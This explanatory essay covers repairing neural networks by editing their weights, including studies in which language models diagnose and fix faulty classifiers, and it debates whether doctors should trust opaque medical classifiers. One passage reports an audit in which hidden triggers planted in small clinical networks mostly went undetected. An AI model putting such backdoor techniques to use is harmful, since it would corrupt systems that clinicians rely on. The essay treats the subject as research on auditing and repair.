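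Guarantees are most valuable where someone can state a rule that must always hold. The third test used a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions and that violated a written safety rule in some situations. The repair enforced the rule on ten two-dimensional slices of the possible situations. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside those slices and broke none of 5,466 correct answers. But the rule covers a five-dimensional region, and the method could handle only two dimensions at a time. The Stanford skin classifier's input has 268,203 dimensions, and nobody has written a rule for melanoma. A developer could guarantee the classifier's answer for one photograph at every brightness between two limits, but that guarantee would not cover a new patient's melanoma.

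Another guaranteed method, REASSURE, adds to the network instead of changing its weights. According to *PRUNE* (2025), REASSURE builds a small patch network for the region around a failing input and combines it with the original network. The patch resembles the extra line of code that The Debugging Book warns against, but that line returns the right answer for only one reported input, while the patch covers a region of similar inputs.

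### Rewriting a rule

All the methods so far start from a list of errors. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) start instead from a concept that the network handles badly. To help an ImageNet classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they made it treat a snowy road like an ordinary one.

They took one photograph of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. At a chosen layer, they recorded the responses going in for the snowy version and the responses coming out for the original. They then changed the layer's weights so that:

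new weights × snowy-road input ≈ ordinary-road output

Many changes to the weights would achieve this, so the method restricts the change to one direction among the layer's inputs, chosen to affect how the layer handles other inputs as little as possible.

The edit improved recognition of several kinds of vehicle on snow, though the only example had been a police van. Fine-tuning on the same example didn't help. The main risk was that the edit would reduce accuracy on photographs in which snow is a useful clue, such as pictures of skis. On 246 ordinary test images containing snow, the network got three fewer right after the edit.

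Another edit made a classifier ignore a shortcut. The model, CLIP, labelled household objects "iPod" if someone stuck paper with that word on them. Editing the model to treat the word as blank paper corrected all of these errors in a small test. The team also ran a larger set of artificial tests, which included giving vehicles wooden wheels. They used three examples from one class. Editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

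Of these methods, this is the closest to correcting a line of code, because one change applies wherever the concept appears. A developer could try the same kind of edit to make a skin classifier treat a ruler as bare skin, but would first have to know about the ruler. The edit would work only if the network represents rulers separately from lesions. Where the two overlap, it could reduce ordinary accuracy, as removing a shortcut's direction did in one of the networks that Pahde's team tested.

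### Larger and newer networks

The largest comparison so far gives little support to methods that change a few weights. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods on five image collections under the same conditions. On average, methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network raised accuracy by 0.17% of its starting value. Methods that change particular layers lowered it by 0.50%, and those that change particular units or weights by 1.01%.

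Arachne became less effective as the task and the network grew. It corrected 12.7% of the errors on handwritten digits, 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.34% on ImageNet. NeuRecover couldn't run on the ImageNet network because no earlier copies of the network were available. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods, since it counts all errors and they work best on one kind of error. Still, none of the 16 methods corrected errors well while also improving accuracy and preserving fairness, resistance to small disturbances and answers that were already right. In interviews cited by You et al., practitioners gave similar worries about side effects as a reason for not using such tools.

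Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report that their method, RepTran, corrects many more errors than Arachne on a vision transformer. RepTran changes 472 weights in the network's last block, where Arachne chose about 11 to change. Across 18 kinds of error, RepTran corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on average and broke 1.5% of the right answers, while Arachne corrected 17.1% and broke 0.2%.

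These percentages can mislead, because a good network has far more right answers to lose than errors to correct. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the most common confusion accounted for 21 errors among the 10,000 test images. RepTran corrected 20 of them, but it also introduced errors on 0.9% of the roughly 9,100 images the network had classified correctly, or about 82 images. These rates don't include any other errors the patch may have corrected. Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable, but on these figures that is true only if the targeted error is about four times as serious as the new ones. A hospital might accept the trade-off if the patch corrected missed melanomas and all the new errors were false alarms.

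Much larger networks may be even harder to repair. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) notes that large models spread information over many weights, which makes faults harder to find and side effects more likely.

### Is the chosen weight the fault?

These algorithms' choice of weights matters. When Sohn and colleagues ran Arachne's search on randomly chosen weights, it never repaired anything. Replacing RepTran's chosen weights with 472 random ones cut the average share of errors corrected from 74.7% to 8.3%.

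But changing a weight can correct an error that the weight didn't cause. The ruler network can be completely repaired in two different places. One repair sets both ruler weights in the first layer to zero, and the other changes the 2 in the last layer to 1. Either makes the ruler irrelevant, so the success of one can't show that the fault was there. The same was true on a larger scale in the provable repair of the ImageNet network, where changing any one of seven of the ten layers could correct all 752 photographs.

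Sohn and colleagues leave open whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all, since nobody made a mistake in writing its weights. In their view, a patch changes the network's priorities without teaching it anything new. They recommend patching as a temporary measure until a team has enough data to retrain the network properly.

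## Can a language model write the repair?

Arachne, NNrepair and similar algorithms use a fixed rule to choose which weights to change, then compute new values for them. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads a trained network's weights, works out what might be wrong, and writes new values for the weights it chooses, without ordinary retraining.

Language models have repaired image classifiers with tens of millions of weights in this way. They do best at repairing damage to a network that used to work, because its original weights are a correct answer to aim for. They do much worse on errors that a network learned from its training images, and those errors are the main concern in a skin classifier.

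### The first demonstrations

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term on November 2. Given the 17,253 weights of a small network, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the video game it played as Breakout. The model also repaired a network of 171,664 weights that steered a simulated car. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, and the network had failed in all 256 attempts. After GPT-6 Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, the network succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts.

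The largest network in the study was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 0.8 billion weights. It often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. GPT-6 Astra traced this repetition to one direction in the responses of two layers and removed that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

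In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) accepts this result but considers it narrow, because the edit removed an obstacle, looping, without adding mathematical ability. The same approach barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a model with 270 million weights that rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi's team also tried each setting only once and did not compare the edit with ways to stop loops that need less computation, such as changing how the model picks its next word.

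The experiments also used different methods. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that GPT-6 Astra read the raw numbers only in the small networks. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, as a human researcher would.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a skilled researcher could have done all of this. The game networks had labelled inputs, and three lines of Python turn their first-layer weights into heat maps that reveal several of the games. Goedecke still considers training the best way to change a network, and compares editing weights to editing machine code, which is possible but usually worse than changing the source code and recompiling. The argument is persuasive against the claim of superhuman skill, but it matters less for debugging. Few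 hospitals employ anyone who can analyse a network's weights, so a tool that only matched such a person would still be useful to them.

### Guessing from familiar datasets

A more serious worry for debugging is that a language model may guess what a network does instead of working it out. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested this on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text and no way to run the networks.

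The model recognised networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and correctly separated the outputs for vehicles from those for animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network. The model still found the two groups, but it named the classes in their usual order, labelling output 2 "bird" when it now stood for "airplane". It also misidentified all three networks trained on pictures of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks.

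The language model often got the arithmetic right but misinterpreted the results. Ahmed tested only whether it could read a network, not edit one, and a model that can run the network could check its guesses. But developers should be wary of a fluent account of a skin classifier's weights, because the language model may be recalling a well-known public collection of skin images rather than interpreting the weights.

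### Classifiers damaged in a move

The most thorough test on vision models so far covers faults that arise when a team moves a working model to a new system. The new system may swap the red and blue values in each picture, or a file converter may store some weights in the wrong order. The model still runs and gives plausible answers, so people may not notice the drop in accuracy.

In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) created such faults in four models. Two were classifiers, ResNet-50 (about 25 million weights) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (about 86 million). The other two were built on ResNet-50; one outlined objects in a picture and the other drew boxes around them.

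Claude Opus 5.5 worked as an agent, meaning that it could write programs and carry out a series of steps without help. It could read all the weights and make up to 50 test runs, each on a few hundred images. It couldn't retrain the model or see the original weights. In every round but the first, it also didn't know whether the model had a fault at all. The team measured each repair by:

recovery = (score after repair − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

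A model counted as repaired if its recovery was at least 0.8. For example, if a fault had lowered accuracy from 80% to 60%, the repair had to raise it to at least 76%.

| Task | Faulty models repaired | Sound models edited |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 67 of 90 | 0 of 12 |
| Outlining objects | 49 of 57 | 0 of 6 |
| Drawing boxes around objects | 7 of 15 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 123 of 162 | 0 of 21 |

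The figure for classifiers combines very different results. In the first round, when the agent knew there was a fault, it repaired 41 of 42. In later rounds, when it didn't know and the faults were harder, it repaired 26 of 48.

None of the agent's edits lowered a model's score by more than 0.03 points, whereas fine-tuning all the weights of classifiers that had no fault on a few hundred labelled images lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 13 points. The agent found it harder to diagnose the fault than to fix it. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none of the runs where its diagnosis was wrong.

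Ahmed's results suggest that the agent might have remembered what these public models look like. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one of them privately and shuffled its internal order without changing what it computed. The agent repaired 8 of 9 faulty versions of this private model and 9 of 9 of the public one. It may still have relied on general knowledge of such networks, but not on remembered values.

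### Undoing a flipped filter

Flipped filters are one of the faults in this study. Some software rotates each filter 180 degrees before sliding it across the image, and some doesn't. A converter that mixes up the two conventions stores the filters the wrong way round.

The filter described earlier has columns of −1, 0 and +1, and its sum was 570 on a patch that turned from dark to light. The flipped filter has +1 on the left and −1 on the right, so its sum on the same patch is −570 and its unit passes on zero. The unit now responds where light turns to dark, and every later layer receives the wrong information.

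To locate such a fault, the agent can use numbers stored in the network itself. ResNet-50 keeps a record of the average and the variance of each filter's responses during training. The agent runs some images through the network and compares the new variances with the stored ones:

deviation of a layer = median over its filters of | ln (measured variance / stored variance) |

A filter whose variance has fallen from 4 to 1 has a deviation of 1.39, and one whose variance is unchanged has a deviation of 0. The fault is probably at the first layer where the deviation jumps. Once the agent has worked out that the filters there are flipped, the repair is simple:

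edit = stored filter flipped again − stored filter

For one row of the example filter, the edit is (−1, 0, +1) − (+1, 0, −1) = (−2, 0, +2). Adding this to the stored row gives (−1, 0, +1), the original values. The repair is exact because flipping a filter twice restores it.

When flipped filters were the only fault, the agent repaired both classifiers and the outlining model every time. The team then made the task harder by flipping the filters in six layers of the outlining model and recalculating the stored statistics to match the damaged network. The comparison of variances now showed nothing unusual. Li and colleagues expected the agent to succeed in at most one of three attempts, but it succeeded in all three. It found that the pattern of large and small weights within the filters was reversed in one part of the network, flipped those filters back, and recalculated the statistics. This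 took 47 or 48 of the 50 permitted runs.

The agent did badly where it had no reliable record of normal behaviour. The box-drawing model's stored statistics don't match its responses even when the model is undamaged, and the agent repaired none of the three versions with flipped filters. ViT-B/16 stores no such statistics. The agent repaired 4 of 12 faulty versions of it and wrongly declared that 4 others were working correctly. When the team supplied statistics from the undamaged model, the agent repaired 8 of the same 12 and recognised a fault in all of them.

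One fault could also hide another. In some models the team both shuffled the inputs of one layer and flipped the filters of another. In 12 runs on ViT-B/16 and the outlining model, the agent never found the flipped filters. It tended to stop after dealing with the larger fault, because the remaining loss looked like chance.

### Would a script do as well?

After the main experiments, Li and colleagues used the agent's solutions to write an ordinary program that tests for each kind of fault they had used. The program repaired 30 of 48 faulty versions of the outlining and box-drawing models, while the agent repaired 33. Neither changed the models that had no faults.

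The team then invented five new kinds of fault, such as shifting every filter by one position or exchanging three pairs of classes. The agent repaired all 15 models with these faults, typically after four test runs, while the program repaired 4. This comparison favours the agent because the researchers chose faults they knew the program did not cover. With five more tests, the program would probably have matched the agent, but someone would have had to think of those tests first.

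The agent's advantage is therefore that nobody has to list the possible faults in advance. A script is better for known faults because it runs in seconds to minutes and gives the same answer every time. A hospital could use an agent to investigate an unexplained loss of accuracy, then add what the agent finds to a script. If the hospital still has the original file, comparing it with the current one is simpler than using an agent or a script, and Li and colleagues also recommend this comparison.

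### Why a learned shortcut is harder

All of these faults can be reversed by a known change that restores the original network exactly or almost exactly. A learned shortcut can't be reversed this way because there are no earlier correct weights to restore, as when a skin classifier has always relied on rulers.

An agent would also lack clues to the error, because the statistics stored in such a classifier come from the same training that taught it to rely on rulers. On new images with the same mix of rulers, the classifier's responses would match those statistics closely, so an agent that looked for a deviation would find none and might declare the classifier sound.

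Faults that researchers create can also leave traces that real ones would not. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) damaged two models that answer questions about pictures, with 256 million and 450 million weights. The original weights had 16-bit precision, but Aluguvelly computed the damage in 32-bit arithmetic, so most of the damaged weights had extra digits. Similarly, if someone multiplied some of the prices on a list of whole pounds by 1.37, you could pick out the altered prices by their pence.

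GPT-6 Astra used the extra digits in the damaged weights to find the damage. Its repairs raised the smaller model's accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, about the level of the undamaged model. Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits, which removed the extra digits but left the damage in place. With the digits removed, the smaller model's accuracy was only 38.8% after the attempted repairs, and the average gain in the larger model fell from about 17 points to about 4.

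This trace can't explain most of the successes in Li's study, because flipping or swapping weights only rearranges existing values. But it is a good reason to distrust a repair study that plants a fault by multiplying weights or adding noise to them, unless the researchers checked for such traces.

### Correcting a confusion between classes

In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) studied errors that classifiers had learned. In one task, a classifier mistook images of one class for another. In a second, it misclassified a subgroup, such as sketches in a collection that also contained photographs. A third task was to move a concept, such as a bird species, to a different class. The networks ranged from ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, to ViT-B/16.

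To correct an error, the language model received the network's responses to eight misclassified images, with their correct classes, and to 64 other images whose answers should stay the same. It never saw the images themselves. It could change any weight, but over 90% of the changes that Claude Opus 5.5 made in a preliminary study were in the last layer. Most of these edits had the same form:

new weights = old weights + β × (*t* − *y*) × *d*ᵀ

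Here *d* has one number per feature and is large for features that respond more to the misclassified images than to the others. The column *t* − *y* is 1 for the correct class, −1 for the class the network wrongly chose, and 0 for the rest, so the edit adds β × *d* to the correct class's weights and subtracts it from the wrong class's weights. This is a rank-one change, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row.

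Suppose a skin classifier mistakes some melanomas for moles, scoring "mole" 2 points higher than "melanoma" on average. In the simplest version of the edit, *d* is 1 for the eight features that differ most and 0 for the others. If those eight responses add up to 6 on average for the missed melanomas, a β of 0.25 raises their average melanoma score and lowers their average mole score by 1.5 each, which puts melanoma ahead by 1 point.

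But the edit also shifts a harmless mole towards melanoma, by 1 point in total if the same responses add up to 2. If "mole" had been ahead by only 0.6, the classifier now labels it melanoma. The edit works well only if the chosen features respond strongly to the missed melanomas and weakly to moles.

Side effects of this kind were common. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the study, accuracy after an edit stayed three to four points below that of the unedited network. That is 300 to 400 more errors in every 10,000 images, which is a lot to add when correcting one confusion. An edit to the last layer also can't separate a lesion from a coloured patch if the same features respond to both. Le and colleagues found this problem when they retrained the last layer of a skin classifier.

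### Training a network to be easy to edit

Ropinski and Kranz try to reduce side effects by preparing the network in advance. Their method, Edit-Ready Training, simulates edits of the kind shown above during training and adds two terms to the loss:

loss = usual loss + *a* × loss on new images of the edited concept + *b* × change in the other predictions

The constants *a* and *b* set the importance of each term. The procedure discards every simulated edit but adjusts the original weights so that a similar edit would work better. This is meant to make each concept depend on a few distinctive features that an edit can change without disturbing the rest.

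This helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit. The table gives the net score, which weighs success against side effects, for two such tasks. Entity-30 contains everyday photographs in 30 broad classes, and Waterbirds is the collection of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

| Task | Language model | Ordinary training | Edit-Ready Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a confusion, Entity-30, ResNet-50 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.46 | 0.79 |
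| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Move a species to another class, Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

In four of the nine combinations of task and network, ordinary networks were already easy to edit, and special training added little on average. The method also cannot help a hospital that has bought a finished classifier, because only the developer can apply it.

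It is unclear how much the language model contributes. The usual edit follows a formula, so a short script could compute it, and Ropinski and Kranz used scripted edits to choose their training settings. Whether a script or a language model makes the edit, someone must first notice the confusion and supply the misclassified images.

### Constructed and learned weights

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) found a sharp divide between two kinds of task in WEBench, the benchmark of 210 tasks on small networks from their paper *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. In some tasks, the weights alone determine the correct answer, as when a network must follow an exact rule. In others, the answer depends on how a trained network behaves on real data that the language model never sees. The photographs in these tasks show cat and dog breeds at only 64 by 64 pixels.

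GPT-6 Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train one. The table shows how many problems it solved.

| Operation | Weights determine the answer | Judged on unseen data | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a damaged network | 59 of 59 | 25 of 79 | 84 of 138 |
| Change a chosen behaviour | 15 of 15 | 23 of 43 | 38 of 58 |
| All ten operations | 448 of 448 | 514 of 742 | 1,218 of 1,461 |

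The last row also includes 271 problems that came with a stated statistical model of the data. GPT-6 Astra solved 256 of them. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on networks with learned weights. The networks were small, so their size can't explain the failures.

Repair had the lowest success rate of the ten operations. One repair problem resembles a mistake that a developer might make in practice, which is to train the last layers of a photo classifier further on wrongly labelled pictures. The language model has to undo the damage without the correct labels. As in Li's study, the original network existed, but here no simple operation, such as flipping a filter, restores it. GPT-6 Astra solved fewer than a third of the repair problems judged on unseen data.

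In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed, the model relied on a false assumption it had not checked. For example, it sometimes assumed that two networks with similar weights would behave alike, or chose the size of a repair without measuring its effect. In five groups of tasks, programs of 2 to 30 lines solved most of the problems. The failures therefore came more from the model's poor choices than from a lack of information in the weights.

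Newer models may already make fewer such mistakes. The researchers gave seven other language models 30 problems from ten tasks on which GPT-6 Astra had done worst. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better than the original and led all the others, including Claude Fable 5.2. But part of the improvement may be due to how the researchers chose the problems. Each model had one attempt at each problem, and some of the original's failures were probably bad luck, so the same model would also tend to score higher on a second attempt. The improvement may be real, but 30 problems chosen this way can't measure its size.

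*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a related benchmark, tests whether language models can identify edits that can't work. It uses networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Some of the requested edits are difficult but possible, while others require knowledge that the network never learned. Three Claude models did no better than random guessing at distinguishing the two.

This weakness matters when a classifier misses a melanoma. The network may have features that distinguish the lesion from a mole but give them too little weight, in which case a small edit could help. If it has no such features, the developer needs more training images. A language model that can't tell the two cases apart could keep adjusting weights until the eight images it was given are classified correctly, while the classifier continues to miss similar melanomas.

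### Auditing a small clinical network

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted shortcuts through the training data, so the flaws in their networks are more like the ruler problem than Li's faults are. They trained networks with 433 to 4,801 weights to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Each request consisted of eight quantities, such as the highest dose allowed to the jawbone, rather than an image. A written protocol with four rules determined which requests needed a physicist's attention.

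In one group of networks, every training request that broke the jawbone rule also broke a rule about the maximum dose. A network could learn to ignore the jawbone, just as a skin classifier can ignore the lesion when a ruler in the photo is enough to predict the diagnosis. It would pass any test with the same pattern but miss requests that broke only the jawbone rule.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights, with no data and no way to run programs. It found the flaw in 16 of 18 networks, including all 15 with a shortcut or a shifted threshold. It found only one of the three hidden triggers, which made a network give the wrong answer within a narrow range of inputs. It repaired all 16 networks whose flaw it had found, changing a median of three weights. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled requests repaired every network but changed nearly all the weights.

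This is good evidence that a language model can remove a learned shortcut from a very small network. But the conditions were far easier than in a skin classifier. The inputs were eight named quantities instead of pixels, and the protocol was a complete specification, so comparing each network's answers with it on many requests was enough to reveal every flaw. Simple statistics on the weights also found the flaws that the language model found in the shortcut and threshold networks, although these statistics were chosen with the types of flaw already known.

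Claude Opus 5.5 was less reliable on healthy networks. It judged only two of five to be healthy without a further message demanding a final answer. In Li's study, Opus 5.5 left all 21 healthy models alone, but there it could run them and measure their accuracy. Reading the weights alone was not enough to certify that a network was correct, even one with only a few hundred weights.

### Writing a medical classifier from scratch

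A language model can also write a whole classifier instead of repairing one. In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to set every weight in small networks, using only a description of the medical task. The networks had 591 to 6,974 weights and took greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each network had ten filters and averaged each filter's response within each region of a 49-region grid. Every weight after that step set how much one filter's response in one region counted for or against a class.

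The table compares the AUC of the written networks with that of the same networks trained on 256 labelled images.

| Task | Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | Written by GPT-6 Astra | Trained on 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on children's chest X-rays | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.914 |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.670 | 0.677 | 0.820 |
| Fourteen findings on adult chest X-rays | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.553 |
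| Abdominal organs on CT scans (average of three views) | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.893 |
| Average of all six tasks | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.828 |

The written networks clearly did better than guessing on most tasks, even though neither language model saw a single image. Each weight also has a purpose, which the language model explained as it wrote the network. But using 256 labelled images worked better than having the language models write their medical knowledge into the weights, except on the adult chest X-rays, where neither approach did much better than guessing.

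A seventh task shows that a clear explanation can still be wrong. The networks had to tell from MRI images whether a uterus bends forwards or backwards. Those written by Claude Opus 5.5 had an average AUC of 0.764, while those written by GPT-6 Astra had 0.136, far worse than guessing. GPT-6 Astra had modelled the bend by comparing the upper and lower parts of the image, but the cervical canal was not in the position this comparison relied on, so its networks ranked the two classes the wrong way round. Reversing their scores would have raised the AUC to 0.864, higher than Claude Opus 5.5's. Knowing to reverse them would have required some labelled images, and training the same network on 117 of them gave an AUC of 0.996.

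## Should doctors trust a classifier they cannot inspect?

GPT-6 Astra explained its uterus classifier clearly, but only labelled images exposed the mistake. Most skin classifiers, by contrast, do well on tests but come with no explanation that a doctor could use. Philosophers call this opacity, meaning that people have no usable explanation of how a classifier reached its output.

Doctors can have good reason to rely on a classifier they cannot inspect if it has done well on patients like theirs. But its measured accuracy is a rate across many patients, so a doctor can't use it to identify which individual answers are wrong. Explanations of the classifier's answers are supposed to help with this, but in experiments so far they have made doctors more confident without reliably helping them reject bad advice.

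### The argument from aspirin

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for accepting opaque classifiers in 2019. He points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers still can't explain why lithium steadies patients' moods. Doctors are justified in using such treatments because patients do better on them. Clinical trials can provide the same kind of evidence for a classifier, so London concludes that doctors should judge it by its results.

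Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long performed drastic breast operations on the theory that removing more tissue would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed it was wrong. In London's view, a hospital that chooses a readable classifier over a more accurate opaque one could harm patients for the sake of an explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque systems, but treats London's point as the best objection to its position.

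Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, replies that a trial of a classifier proves less than a trial of a drug. A drug trial's result often carries over to other hospitals if the trial included the relevant kinds of patient, whereas a classifier's result may not carry over to another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a classifier for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Similarly, the commercial skin classifier tested in Queensland had done much better in Europe and America.

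This weakens the comparison with drugs, but so far it only justifies more testing, not inspection. Local testing is slow, though. A clinic where 2% of patients have melanoma must examine about 1,000 people to collect 20 cases. If the classifier's sensitivity had fallen from 95% to 85%, it would still have about an 18% chance of catching at least 19 of the 20, in which case the clinic would not notice the drop.

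### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from a theory of knowledge. Their first premise is that nobody can follow a large network's computation. Nobody who stopped it halfway could say how it had reached that state or what it would do next. Their second premise is that explanation tools don't solve this problem. A heat map comes from another algorithm, so a doctor unsure whether to trust the classifier must also decide whether to trust the map.

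Their alternative is computational reliabilism, a view that Durán first developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing the results of a process that is right most of the time. The formal version compares two probabilities:

P(next result is right, given a reliable process) > P(next result is right, given an unreliable process that has been right by luck)

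Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable. A hospital could compare a skin classifier's answers with biopsy results (validation) and check that its scores stay the same when a ruler appears in the photo (robustness). The hospital could also look at the classifier's record in other clinics and ask experienced dermatologists to judge its answers.

Grote objects that the formal condition is too weak, because a classifier that barely improved on a very poor one would meet it. The four kinds of evidence also have no thresholds, so a hospital still has to decide how many biopsies are enough and how large a fall in accuracy it will tolerate.

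If testing can justify trust in a classifier that nobody can inspect, it can also justify trust in an explanation tool, so the argument against heat maps is weaker than it seems. For example, a developer could check whether cropping out a ruler that the heat map highlights lowers the classifier's score. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they include transparency among their signs of reliability. At one point they even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that trust doesn't require it.

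A doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without yet being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection. Two doctors may both believe the warning and put safety first, yet one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

### The case for readable models

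Cynthia Rudin, who published the matching "husky" and "flute" heat maps, rejects after-the-fact explanations of opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that such an explanation can never be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which ones.

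Rudin's second premise is that readable models are often just as accurate. The main example comes from criminal justice. A list of three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 pieces of information. The algorithm behind the short list minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

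With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place.

Models with fewer inputs also give people fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. For the four counts of the ABCD rule, the chance is about 4%.

Testing can miss errors that a doctor would notice by inspecting the model. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia model that learned to rate patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients did well because hospitals had treated them intensively, but the model had no information about the treatment. More test cases from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, while a doctor who read a rule saying that asthma lowers the risk would have objected at once.

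Defenders of testing are right that the model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who needed care. But testing that use in a trial would have meant giving some asthmatic patients less treatment, whereas reading the rule puts nobody at risk.

Rudin concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. The rule is reasonable, but it may exclude few skin classifiers, because the strongest evidence for equal accuracy comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as age and past offences, rather than from images. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy. The concept bottleneck models described earlier achieved this on knee X-rays but not on birds.

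Grote discusses a 2021 breast-cancer network that compares the edge of a lesion with typical examples, using areas that radiologists had marked. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and nobody has established how it compares with an unrestricted network. In the doctoral thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra doubts that readable models can keep up, since they depend on people's understanding of a disease, which may grow more slowly than the supply of data and computing power. Grote would still accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for more consistent results across hospitals, and presents this as a value judgement.

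Another argument for readable models applies even if they are less accurate. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it, and doctors may ignore a tool they don't understand. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 100 melanomas. An opaque classifier flags 90 of them, but the doctors act on only 60% of its flags, so they catch 54. A readable one flags 80, and the doctors act on 80% of its flags, so they catch 64. These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if doctors follow advice they claim to distrust.

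### False reassurance

There is some evidence that doctors do trust classifiers they cannot inspect. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in health, studied how experts and non-experts use medical advice they believe came from a machine. The experts rated this advice as less reliable than human advice, but it influenced their final decisions as much as the non-experts', according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk Ghassemi gave in September 2020. Some doctors reached the right diagnosis only when the advice was correct.

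Ghassemi argues that explanations could worsen doctors' overreliance on a classifier. People tend to trust a machine too much when they think it can do something they can't or expect it to reduce a risk, and both beliefs are common in emergency and intensive care. An explanation can increase their trust even when the advice is wrong. Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people who saw a model's full formula caught fewer of its obvious errors than people who saw only its answers. This result also counts against Rudin, because the formula accurately described the model. Grote suggests that too much information may have distracted the participants.

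Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published a longer version of the argument in 2021. They called it a false hope that current methods could explain individual decisions, and recommended thorough validation instead. That year, the philosopher Boris Babic and colleagues called what people gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

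*Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that explanations may raise doctors' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how doctors see and interpret them. Ghassemi doesn't want to abandon explanations, which can help auditors find flaws and biases. Rudin similarly concedes that even an explained model would have exposed the shortcut in Zech's X-ray classifier. An auditor can compare hundreds of explanations and test what they suggest, which a doctor can't do with one patient and a few minutes.

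### Catching the error in front of you

In the clinic of 1,000 people, 785 received a negative result, and one of them had melanoma. Testing shows that such errors are rare, but the doctor can't use it to identify that patient.

An explanation can help a doctor only if it looks different when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a doctor judges whether each explanation is convincing. The table compares a poor explanation tool with a good one.

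| | Poor tool | Good tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a convincing explanation | 81 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Chance that a convincingly explained answer is wrong | 9% | 2% |
| Chance that an unconvincingly explained answer is wrong | 18% | 47% |

With the poor tool, a convincing explanation lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 9%. Saliency maps often seem closer to the poor tool, because a map that highlights the mole is as consistent with a wrong answer as with a right one.

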